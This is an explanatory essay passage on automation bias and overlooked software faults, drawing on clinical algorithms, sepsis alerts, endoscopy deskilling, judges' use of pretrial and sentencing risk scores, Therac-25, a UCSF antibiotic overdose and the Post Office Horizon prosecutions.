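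A hypothetical example shows why a doctor would be unlikely to notice the fault. A programme offers a nurse's support to anyone whose care an algorithm predicts will cost more than $10,000 over the next year. Carol, who is white, has three chronic illnesses and sees a specialist for each. Her care costs $4,000 per illness, so the algorithm predicts $12,000 and she gets the support. Denise, who is Black, has four chronic illnesses but lives far from a clinic and struggles to take time off work. She receives half as much care for each illness, so the algorithm predicts $8,000 and she does not get the support, although she is sicker.

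Both predictions are correct. At the end of the year, Carol's bill is $12,000 and Denise's is $8,000. Both charts are accurate and up to date. Carol's doctor sees a sick patient get help, while Denise's doctor sees a sick patient just miss the cut-off and may assume that the programme had few places.

A doctor who treated both women might notice that the sicker one had the lower score, but one pair would prove little, because costs differ for many reasons and the algorithm would also rank some white patients below healthier Black patients. The pattern appears only when someone groups many patients by score and compares how sick the Black and white patients in each group are.

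A second or third doctor would not have found the fault, since each would have looked at one chart at a time and seen nothing wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would also have missed it, because such a test compares predicted costs with actual costs. The doctors therefore fall outside the definition of shared blindness. The case for applying the term to the health systems' analysts and managers is stronger, because they could have compared scores with diagnoses and race, and they knew or could have asked what the algorithm predicted.

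### Drift and alert fatigue

Some systems work well when a hospital installs them but become less accurate later. This performance drift happens when patients, treatments or record-keeping change while the software stays the same. For example, a sepsis model could drift if nurses began typing breathing rates into notes instead of the numeric field.

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe a study of models that predicted acute kidney injury. As the condition became less common, the models produced more false positives. Arithmetic explains part of this effect. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients who will develop a condition and 10% of those who will not. Among 1,000 patients, it gives these results:

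| Patients who develop the condition | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% |

The number of alerts has fallen from 150 to 125, but each one is now much less likely to be correct. Staff may welcome the quieter shifts without realising this.

The Epic Sepsis Model also drifted. Its accuracy dropped significantly as the mix of patients changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a STAT analysis cited in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). Dutta and colleagues checked the second version for drift week by week and found none, but their study lasted less than six months.

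Alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts when most of them are false, makes drift harder to notice. Suppose the share of correct alerts falls from 12% to 8%. A standard statistical test would need the outcomes of about 880 alerts from before the change and 880 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A nurse who receives ten alerts a week would need more than three years to see all 1,760, and she would have to remember how each one turned out. If she has learned to close them unread, she has no impression of their accuracy.

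A drop in the number of sick patients the model flags is even harder to notice, because nobody can count alerts that never appear, as with the unannounced events in Skitka's experiments.

Challen and colleagues note that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been right, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Staff who trust a good model may therefore not notice when its performance drifts. They may also miss a decline in a poor model because they have stopped paying attention to it.

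Muting repeat alerts, the usual remedy for alert fatigue, can hide important ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting them, for example for eight hours after each alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, which silenced the alert that would have mattered. Staff would have received fewer alerts, with no sign that any were missing.

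Gena Lawday, the chief quality officer of UVA Community Health in Virginia, says that clinicians may see a tool gradually become less reliable rather than clearly fail. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, she adds that most organisations may have nobody responsible for monitoring AI after installation, though they do for medicines and equipment. Divided responsibility left the same gap on the imagined ward, but here the problem recurs whenever the patients or the paperwork change.

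### Endoscopists working without AI

Staff can catch a system's faults only if they can do the task without it. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen, and trials have shown that these tools help endoscopists find more of them.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues asked what happens when endoscopists who have worked with an AI tool examine patients without it. They studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the rest in the three months after.

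Once endoscopists had been exposed to AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and other factors, the researchers found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI was partly to blame.

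According to a Scimex media release, the researchers stress the limits of an observational study. They compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and had no group of centres that carried on without it. A change in workload or in the patients referred could have lowered detection over the same period. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The endoscopists may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to a tool that pointed out growths. That would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but no better for patients whose growths were missed.

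However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about colonoscopy with computer-aided detection. The Polish result is therefore best treated as a warning, and the study needs repeating elsewhere, preferably with a comparison group.

If the effect is real, it matters more for a team than the six-point drop suggests. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma. Endoscopists would then have missed adenomas in 29% of these patients before exposure and 44% after it. If two endoscopists had examined each patient independently, the share missed by both would have been 8% before and 19% after. A second opinion would still help, but joint misses would more than double because the whole department had learned to work with the same tool.

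### How many hospitals test locally

Epic and the critics of its sepsis model both recommend local validation, in which a hospital tests a system on its own patients. Research published in 2025 by Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Of those, 61% said they had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested it for bias. About a quarter of all American hospitals therefore used predictive models without checking their accuracy locally.

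Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them, MedTech Dive reports. But 79% of hospitals with models used some from the company that supplied their electronic records. Buyers may assume that the supplier has done the testing, but Epic, one such supplier, expects its customers to tune and validate the models. The figures are also self-reported, and a hospital that ran one test before installation and a hospital that tests every month could both answer yes.

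Local tests do find faults, as when Michigan discovered that the sepsis model was much weaker than Epic's figures suggested. The four-site study of the second version showed that hospitals need very different settings. To flag 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Copying Michigan's setting would have given Emory's staff many more alerts than they needed to flag 60%. Michigan's alerts would have missed more septic patients at a threshold of 37.

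The same study found a limit that affected one hospital more than another, which a national average would not show. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. Staff who knew only the model's AUC would not know how many of their patients met the definition before the scores were reliable.

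The timing of a hospital's tests also matters. Mass General Brigham ran its silent test before deciding whether to show the scores to clinicians, so it could measure false alarms without exposing staff to them. Michigan's 2021 study used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and its results appeared after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. But a silent test cannot show how staff will respond. At Duke, nurses had to work for months before doctors acted on warnings from Sepsis Watch.

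A test can also miss a fault by measuring the wrong thing. Comparing predicted and actual costs would have shown no fault in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Counting only each patient's highest score would have hidden most of the false alarms at Tufts. A definition of sepsis that requires treatment leaves out the patients whose sepsis both the algorithm and the doctors missed. To find those patients, a hospital would need doctors to review a random sample of charts from patients with low scores and no treatment for sepsis, which takes far more staff time than an automated report.

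Hospitals with less money are the least likely to evaluate the algorithms they use. Nong told the University of Minnesota that many better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy off-the-shelf products that may not suit their patients. The best evidence of faults in the sepsis model comes from large academic centres with data scientists on staff. A small hospital could run the same software for years with a worse fault and never produce a study, because nobody there has time to compare the software's scores with patients' outcomes.

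## Studies of judges using risk scores

Researchers have used court records of judges' decisions to count how often judges follow risk scores, and for which defendants. Courts cannot check every defendant's score against what happened later, as a hospital with enough analysts can do with sepsis scores, because a defendant in jail has little chance to reoffend or miss a hearing.

Most of these studies come from the United States, where judges use risk scores at two main points. Before trial, a score can influence whether a judge sets money bail, a sum that the defendant must deposit to leave jail. At sentencing, it can influence whether a convicted person goes to prison and for how long. The pretrial decision affects many people, since about 65% of those in American jails are awaiting trial, according to Albright's slides for *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

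### From points to a recommendation

Kentucky's pretrial tool in 2011 was a checklist. A court officer added up points for facts about the defendant. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then telephoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within minutes.

Suppose such a tool gives five points for a pending charge, two for a missed court date and seven for earlier felony convictions. (The cut-offs are Kentucky's, but these points are invented.) A man with a pending charge and one missed court date has seven points, so his level is moderate. If a clerk attaches another man's felony convictions to his file, his score rises to 14 and his level to high. The judge hears only "high", just as she would if the convictions were his.

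The judge learns from the level that people with similar records tend to cause more trouble than people at lower levels, but not how much more, because the levels are only relative. She also cannot tell whether this particular man will offend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), a study of Virginia's courts, found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The scores still sorted many defendants into higher-risk and lower-risk groups.

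Other courts give judges more detail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use, takes nine factors from a person's age and criminal history and produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also produces a warning flag for violent crime. A second step turns these results into a recommendation, such as release with monitoring. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local officials, including prosecutors and public defenders, choose which recommendation goes with which scores. Their choices reflect local policy, law and budgets.

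Two counties could therefore recommend different treatment for defendants with identical scores. A judge who treats the recommendation as a scientific prediction would be mistaken, because it is a local policy.

### Why needless detention goes unnoticed

When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the police record it and a newspaper may print the judge's name, but no later event reveals the mistake when she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

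A hypothetical judge sees 100 defendants whom the software rates as high risk, 30 of whom would offend if released. She releases 20 and jails 80, and her choices are no better than chance.

| | Would offend if free | Would not offend |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 6, and the judge hears about them | 14 |
| Jailed | 24 | 56, and nobody can identify them |

The judge jailed 56 people who would not have offended and released six who went on to offend, but she hears only about the six. More years of this experience would make her more cautious but not more accurate. Her colleagues get the same kind of feedback, so their advice would not correct the bias.

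Researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge was right to depart from a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops statistical methods to deal with this gap in bail decisions. In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

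A judge who often overrides a score may therefore not be catching its errors. But the study measured accuracy by whether defendants got into trouble before trial, and a judge may have other reasons for a decision.

### Resistance in courts and newsrooms

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, studied how web journalists and legal professionals in criminal courts use algorithms in their daily work. The journalists had software that measured how many people read each article, and the legal professionals had risk scores. *Algorithms in practice* (2017), her article on this fieldwork, reports surprising similarities between the two groups. According to Stanford News (2017), both used the software differently from how it was intended to be used.

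Christin calls this gap "decoupling" and describes three ways people limited the software's influence: foot-dragging, such as leaving a score unread in the file; gaming, or manipulating the software to get the result they wanted; and open criticism.

Override counts miss cases where professionals game the score. If a probation officer thinks a score is too high and lowers it by changing a doubtful answer, the officer appears in the record to have agreed with the software. The judge receives a score that partly reflects the officer's own opinion but looks like independent evidence.

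Journalists have a better chance than judges of finding out when their software misleads them. An editor who changes a headline can see within the hour whether more people read the article, but a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether detention was necessary.

Judges can also ignore a tool because of how their court introduced it. For a 2023 study, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania. She found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool and called it useless. She attributed this to local customs about pre-sentence reports, changes that had weakened the tool, and poor communication with judges. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises researchers for assuming, without evidence, that people rely on such tools uncritically.

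### Kentucky's return to old habits

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Those defendants made up 90% of cases, but before the law judges had granted such release in only 32%. Judges could still set money bail by giving a brief reason over the telephone.

Law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people in Kentucky released without having to post bail then rose by 13 percentage points within months, according to The Intercept (2020). By early 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. Kentucky had switched to the PSA in 2013, so the decline spanned two tools. In a later brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the median Kentucky judge followed the recommendation 37% of the time.

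Albright (2025) tested two explanations for why a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it was based on risk levels they already knew before the law. If recommendations affect judges only by improving their predictions, this one should have had no effect. If recommendations also protect judges from blame, judges should have more often released defendants without money bail at low and moderate risk, where the recommendation applied.

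Albright compared these cases with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation, before and after the law took effect. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% at low and moderate risk. Part of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk level and now had to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases and concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

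Another test covered people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. The judge had little need for software to see that they were low risk, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results fit the idea that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed an offense, the judge could say she had followed the recommendation. But Albright could not observe judges' motives. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect the recommendation because it came from the state legislature, and might have cared less about advice from a software company.

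A judge who follows a risk score to protect herself differs from one with automation bias, because she may know that the score is not very accurate. From the outside, her decision looks the same as that of a colleague who trusts the score completely.

### The same score, a different decision

Albright found that judges in Kentucky set money bail against the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. A judge could have had a reason in each case, such as a detail of the alleged offence. The difference becomes clear only when someone compares many cases with the same score, as with the cost-based algorithm that passed over sicker Black patients.

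Researchers disagree about how Kentucky's tool affected racial inequality overall. The Montreal institute's summary cites evidence that it increased disparities in pretrial release. Stevenson's 2018 study found no effect on disparities in detention after she accounted for different trends across the state's regions. Regional differences matter because counties where judges respond strongly to the recommendation may also have an unusual racial mix. The statewide gap can then change even if each judge treats all defendants alike.

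An approaching election can also change how judges use a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail decisions by judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual practice, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. It is unlikely that their trust in the algorithm rose and fell within a few weeks. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) likewise links judges' use of scores in pretrial hearings to tensions within the court system.

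Risk scores reduced detention in one large Texas county. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after the county adopted the scores. After adoption, more defendants were released without a financial bond and fewer stayed in jail. However, this comparison captures only the immediate response, and Kentucky's judges also responded strongly at first.

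### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. The state aimed to use them to divert many low-risk nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. For sex offenders, a high score allowed a longer recommended sentence.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to risk scores by comparing people whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These people have almost the same risk but receive different recommendations. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

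The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the software gave them higher scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people seem less to blame for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the scores changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

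| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Judges therefore protected young people from most of the score's effect. They may have predicted reoffending well but considered the risk a poor reason to imprison a 19-year-old. Counting each override as a failure to follow the evidence would miss this possibility. The published version, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also concludes that judges departed from recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had other objectives.

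The study found no statewide increase in racial disparities, although it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did increase in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores there, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Sex offenders' sentences fell on average, although the policy authorised only longer ones. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone unnecessarily. A low score may have protected judges from criticism, as the lenient recommendation may have done in Kentucky.

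*Judging Risk* found that Virginia's judges varied widely in how they used the scores, and a survey of their attitudes found them divided. This makes it less likely that one mistaken belief spread through the whole profession, although the judges in a single courthouse could still share one.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Changes in the law or in the mix of cases can distort comparisons over time. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin, by varying whether the judge received the PSA. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment of the PSA essentially random. At the first hearing, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signed promise to return. The assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and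 2019.

The researchers could work out the PSA's recommendation even in cases where the judge had not received it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, or about one extra agreement in every 18 cases. The standard error was 2.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 9.5 points.

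In the half of the trial where the judge did not see the recommendations, the judge's decisions still matched about 70% of them. Most of the agreement in the other half, where the judge did see them, would therefore have occurred anyway. The PSA had little overall effect on decisions, and it did not make the judge's choice of cash bail more accurate.

The trial measured ordinary use, and nobody planted errors in the scores, so it cannot show how often a judge would notice that a score was based on the wrong person's record. The judge also had information besides the score, since a prosecutor sometimes described the arrest and the law required the judge to consider factors such as ties to the community.

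A judge's habits may also depend on how often she sees the scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who received the PSA in different shares of their cases and responded to it differently, and examined how their behaviour would change the PSA's measured effect. A court that shows judges the PSA in every case might therefore get a different result from the trial's.

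Judges in a related trial in four Utah counties had fewer ways to notice a mistake. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that they made the first release decision from an electronic file, without a hearing. The file held the charges, a police statement and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA. Judges could also choose to search for the person's criminal history online. If the PSA had counted someone else's convictions, a judge who skipped the search would have had little chance of finding out, and no defence lawyer was present to object.

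### Low override rates in Spain

Prison staff and police in Spain seem to accept most risk ratings, whereas the median judge in Kentucky rejected most recommendations. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violent reoffending or failure to return from leave. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff had disagreed with its result in only 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that officers accepted its rating about 95% of the time.

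Both figures measure agreement by people other than judges. The RisCanvi figure covers prison professionals who accepted a risk level, which is then considered along with other material in decisions about leave or parole. The VioGén figure covers police officers who accepted a rating that sets the minimum protection for a woman. A judge decides separately whether to issue a restraining order. Officers could raise a VioGén rating but not lower it, so those who thought a rating was too high had to keep it and were counted as agreeing.

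The officers who accepted these VioGén ratings had also supplied much of the information behind them by filling in a form after talking to the woman. An officer who believes she is in serious danger may choose the more severe answer to a borderline question, which can raise the rating without an override.

Even if every override were an honest disagreement, the override rate would not show how many errors people caught. In this invented example, two prisons each make 1,000 assessments and override 32 of them, or 3.2%.

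| | Prison A | Prison B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the software | 35 | 200 |
| Wrong results that staff overrode | 30 | 10 |
| Correct results that staff overrode | 2 | 22 |
| Share of wrong results caught | 86% | 5% |

Staff in Prison A have good software and check it well. Staff in Prison B miss nearly every error and reject more correct results than wrong ones. To tell the prisons apart, someone would have to find out which results were wrong. It would also help to know how often staff would reach the same result without the software, which researchers measured for the judge in the Wisconsin trial.

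Deaths also provide evidence about VioGén, but they are hard to interpret. In a judicial review described by the *New York Times*, 55 of 98 women who were killed after the system assessed them had a negligible or low rating. This shows that a low rating did not mean a woman was safe, but not that officers overlooked an error they could have found, because some of those women may have had no recognisable warning signs. If nine out of ten women receive one of the two lowest ratings, most killings could fall in that group even though women with higher ratings each faced about seven times the risk.

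### Written warnings after *State v. Loomis*

Some courts have tried to prevent over-reliance by warning judges about a score's limits. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the appeal of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge had seen a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high-risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the assessment because the developer kept its method secret.

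The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that:

- the developer does not disclose how it calculates the score
- the score relies on data about groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
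- some studies had asked whether it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often
- the developer designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities after sentencing.

A judge can do little about most of these limits while sentencing one person, because she cannot inspect a secret formula or run a validation study. The warning also does not direct her to facts she can check, such as whether the convictions behind the score belong to the defendant. The court noted that Loomis could verify his own answers and his public criminal record, which leaves much of that checking to the defence.

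Most evidence on whether such warnings change decisions is indirect. General warnings did little to stop the students in Skitka's research from following wrong instructions. According to a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the Wisconsin warning was unlikely to make judges much more sceptical, partly because they lack the means to evaluate the tools. More detailed explanations may not help either. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, eight judges saw how a change in a defendant's history would have altered the PSA's recommendation, but this information did not change their decisions.

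Judges' own accounts cannot establish whether a risk score affected a sentence. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but he could not check, because he had already seen the score. A drop in the use of COMPAS after 2016 would not prove that the warning worked, since judges in Kentucky and Virginia moved away from their tools without one. A court could test the warning by adding it to a random half of its reports and comparing how closely the sentences in each half follow the scores.

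The European Union's AI Act likewise relies partly on people's awareness of automation bias. Wisconsin's warning at least lists specific weaknesses in one tool, but judges who read the same paragraph in hundreds of reports may stop noticing it.

### Selective use, disregard or blindness

The American records suggest that judges used risk scores selectively rather than accepting whatever the software produced. Judges followed scores more when a recommendation could shield them from blame or an election was near, and less when the defendant was young. Pennsylvania's judges came closer to ignoring the scores, and Kentucky's moved in that direction over several years.

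Shared blindness is harder to find in these records because it concerns specific faults, and the studies measured agreement. Needless detention usually doesn't qualify because neither the judge nor the lawyers can detect it, since they can't know what a jailed person would have done if released. An error in a criminal record is detectable, because the officer who enters the convictions, the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge may all be able to check them against the court file. Each may expect one of the others to do it.

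Using risk scores selectively offers little protection against scores based on someone else's convictions. A judge who discounts a high score because the defendant is 19 may accept the same score for a man of 40 without checking that the convictions behind it are his. Her leniency towards the younger defendant would make her appear, in the court's data, to be assessing the software independently.

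## Inquiries and case reports from hospitals and courts

Court statistics show how often judges depart from a risk score, but not why a clerk, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge might all let the same wrong entry through. Investigators can find out by following one failure from person to person. Four failures are documented well enough to do this: a series of radiation overdoses, an antibiotic overdose, the British Post Office prosecutions, and two American court orders that staff drafted with the help of AI. The radiation machine delivered treatment and the Post Office system kept accounts. Neither recommended decisions, but professionals using them decided what to do based on what a screen showed.

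### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from public documents.

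| Accident | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | A patient said the machine had burned her, and a matching red mark later appeared on her back | AECL told the clinic's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | The machine stopped five times and displayed "no dose" | The operator pressed the "proceed" key after each of the first four stops, and a technician then found nothing wrong |
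| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Striped reddening appeared on a patient's hip | The clinic continued her treatment, and AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | The screen showed "Malfunction 54" | The operator pressed "proceed", and the clinic resumed treatments after engineers found no fault |
| April 1986, Tyler | The same message appeared, and the operator heard the patient moan | The clinic's physicist took the machine out of service |
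| January 1987, Yakima | The machine paused and displayed a very low dose | The operator pressed "proceed" |

The machine paused often, and the operators had learned to treat these stops as harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. Most messages gave only a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator had reason to think the patient had received too little radiation. He had received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The intercom and the video monitor were not working that day, so she could not hear or see him.

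Staff who suspected the machine asked its manufacturer, AECL. AECL sent Yakima two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then it knew about the accident at Hamilton and had modified the machine in response. After the first Tyler accident, its representatives told the clinic that they knew of no overdoses. Each clinic had to weigh one strange injury against an expert's assurance. Four of the 11 machines overdosed at least one patient. A physicist who had known about the other clinics' patients would have had much better grounds to stop using the machine.

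AECL's engineers looked for the fault in the wrong place. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it, and that the company later investigated only the hardware. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a small switch, even though it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned that part of the machine and claimed this had reduced the hazard at least 100,000-fold. The Yakima machine received the modification in September 1985 and injured a patient in December.

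Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the trigger by working with the operator after the second accident there. She had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back and corrected it within seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. AECL's engineers had not seen the fault because they typed too slowly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a set of lecture slides by Feitelson, calls this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of events. The second Yakima overdose came from a different software fault, so fixing the one found at Tyler would not have prevented it.

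Clinicians could not have read the code, so they could not have found the bug. But they could have noticed that the machine was injuring people, because patients told them so. Their shared mistake was to treat those complaints as less reliable than a screen. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson finds that many engineers still trust software too much, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

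### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from gaps in what designers asked the software to do. In July 2013, software that worked as designed helped cause an overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *The Overdose* (2015), a series of articles by the UCSF physician Robert Wachter, describes how it happened.

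Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in the hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, a dose the hospital's software recorded as 160 milligrams. Hospital policy required doctors to calculate doses by weight for patients under 40 kilograms, and Garcia weighed 38.6. A young doctor ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 193 milligrams.

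The pharmacist saw that no tablet matched this dose. Another policy prevented him from rounding by more than 5%, so he asked the doctor to enter the order again as 160 milligrams. She typed 160, but the field was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software calculated

160 × 38.6 = 6,176 milligrams, or about 38½ tablets.

The doctor closed an alert warning of an overdose. The pharmacist also received an alert and approved the order. They had just agreed on 160, and that was the number they saw. Wachter reports that the hospital processed about 350,000 medication orders a month and that its pharmacists received alerts on nearly half of them. The warning about a 39-fold overdose looked much like warnings about trivial differences.

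A robot then packed the tablets. Rough Type, a blog that quotes Wachter's account, says that a human pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something wrong. UCSF had installed the robot in 2010 for $7 million, and its chief executive had described it as a first step towards eliminating human error.

The last person who could have stopped the overdose was Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months. GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) recounts that the dose seemed large to her. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the first tablet's barcode, which confirmed that the order was for 39 tablets, and wondered whether the patient was in a research programme. The guess had some basis, because UCSF had chosen not to set firm maximum doses, partly so that research patients could receive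 unusual ones. The patient, Garcia, swallowed all the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Two of the hospital's safety rules made this mistake possible. Without the weight policy, the doctor could have ordered one tablet from the start, and if the pharmacist had been allowed to round the dose, the doctor would not have entered it again.

The later checks could not find the error because they all relied on the same order. Scanning a barcode only checks whether a tablet matches the order, not whether the order makes sense. If one order in 10,000 were wrong when it left the pharmacist, one in 10,000 would still be wrong at the bedside, even if the robot and the scanner worked perfectly. Levitt could have caught the error by trusting her surprise, but the scan made her doubt her own judgement.

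Wachter uses the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. In an excerpt at Longreads, he concludes that adding slices or shrinking the holes generally works better than trying to stop people from making mistakes. But the robot and the scanner at UCSF were added safeguards that had the same weakness.

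### The Post Office prosecutions

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. When a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted. According to the public inquiry, about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted across the United Kingdom between 1999 and 2015 (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Kahn and colleagues cited an earlier count of 736. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

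The sub-postmasters saw the fault first. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the Post Office's helplines 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. Like staff at the Therac-25 clinics, each sub-postmaster knew only about their own case, and many callers later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems.

The Post Office's auditors visited branches, counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. When the two differed, the count alone could not show which was wrong. The auditors treated Horizon's figure as correct, so they recorded a loss.

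The Post Office's own investigator reported that he could find no evidence of theft by Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmistress in Hampshire, but the Post Office charged her with theft anyway. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, and it expected her to repay the money and not to blame Horizon, its accounting system. The Court of Appeal set out this history in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), when it quashed 39 convictions. The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, so no outside lawyer had to be satisfied that any money was missing.

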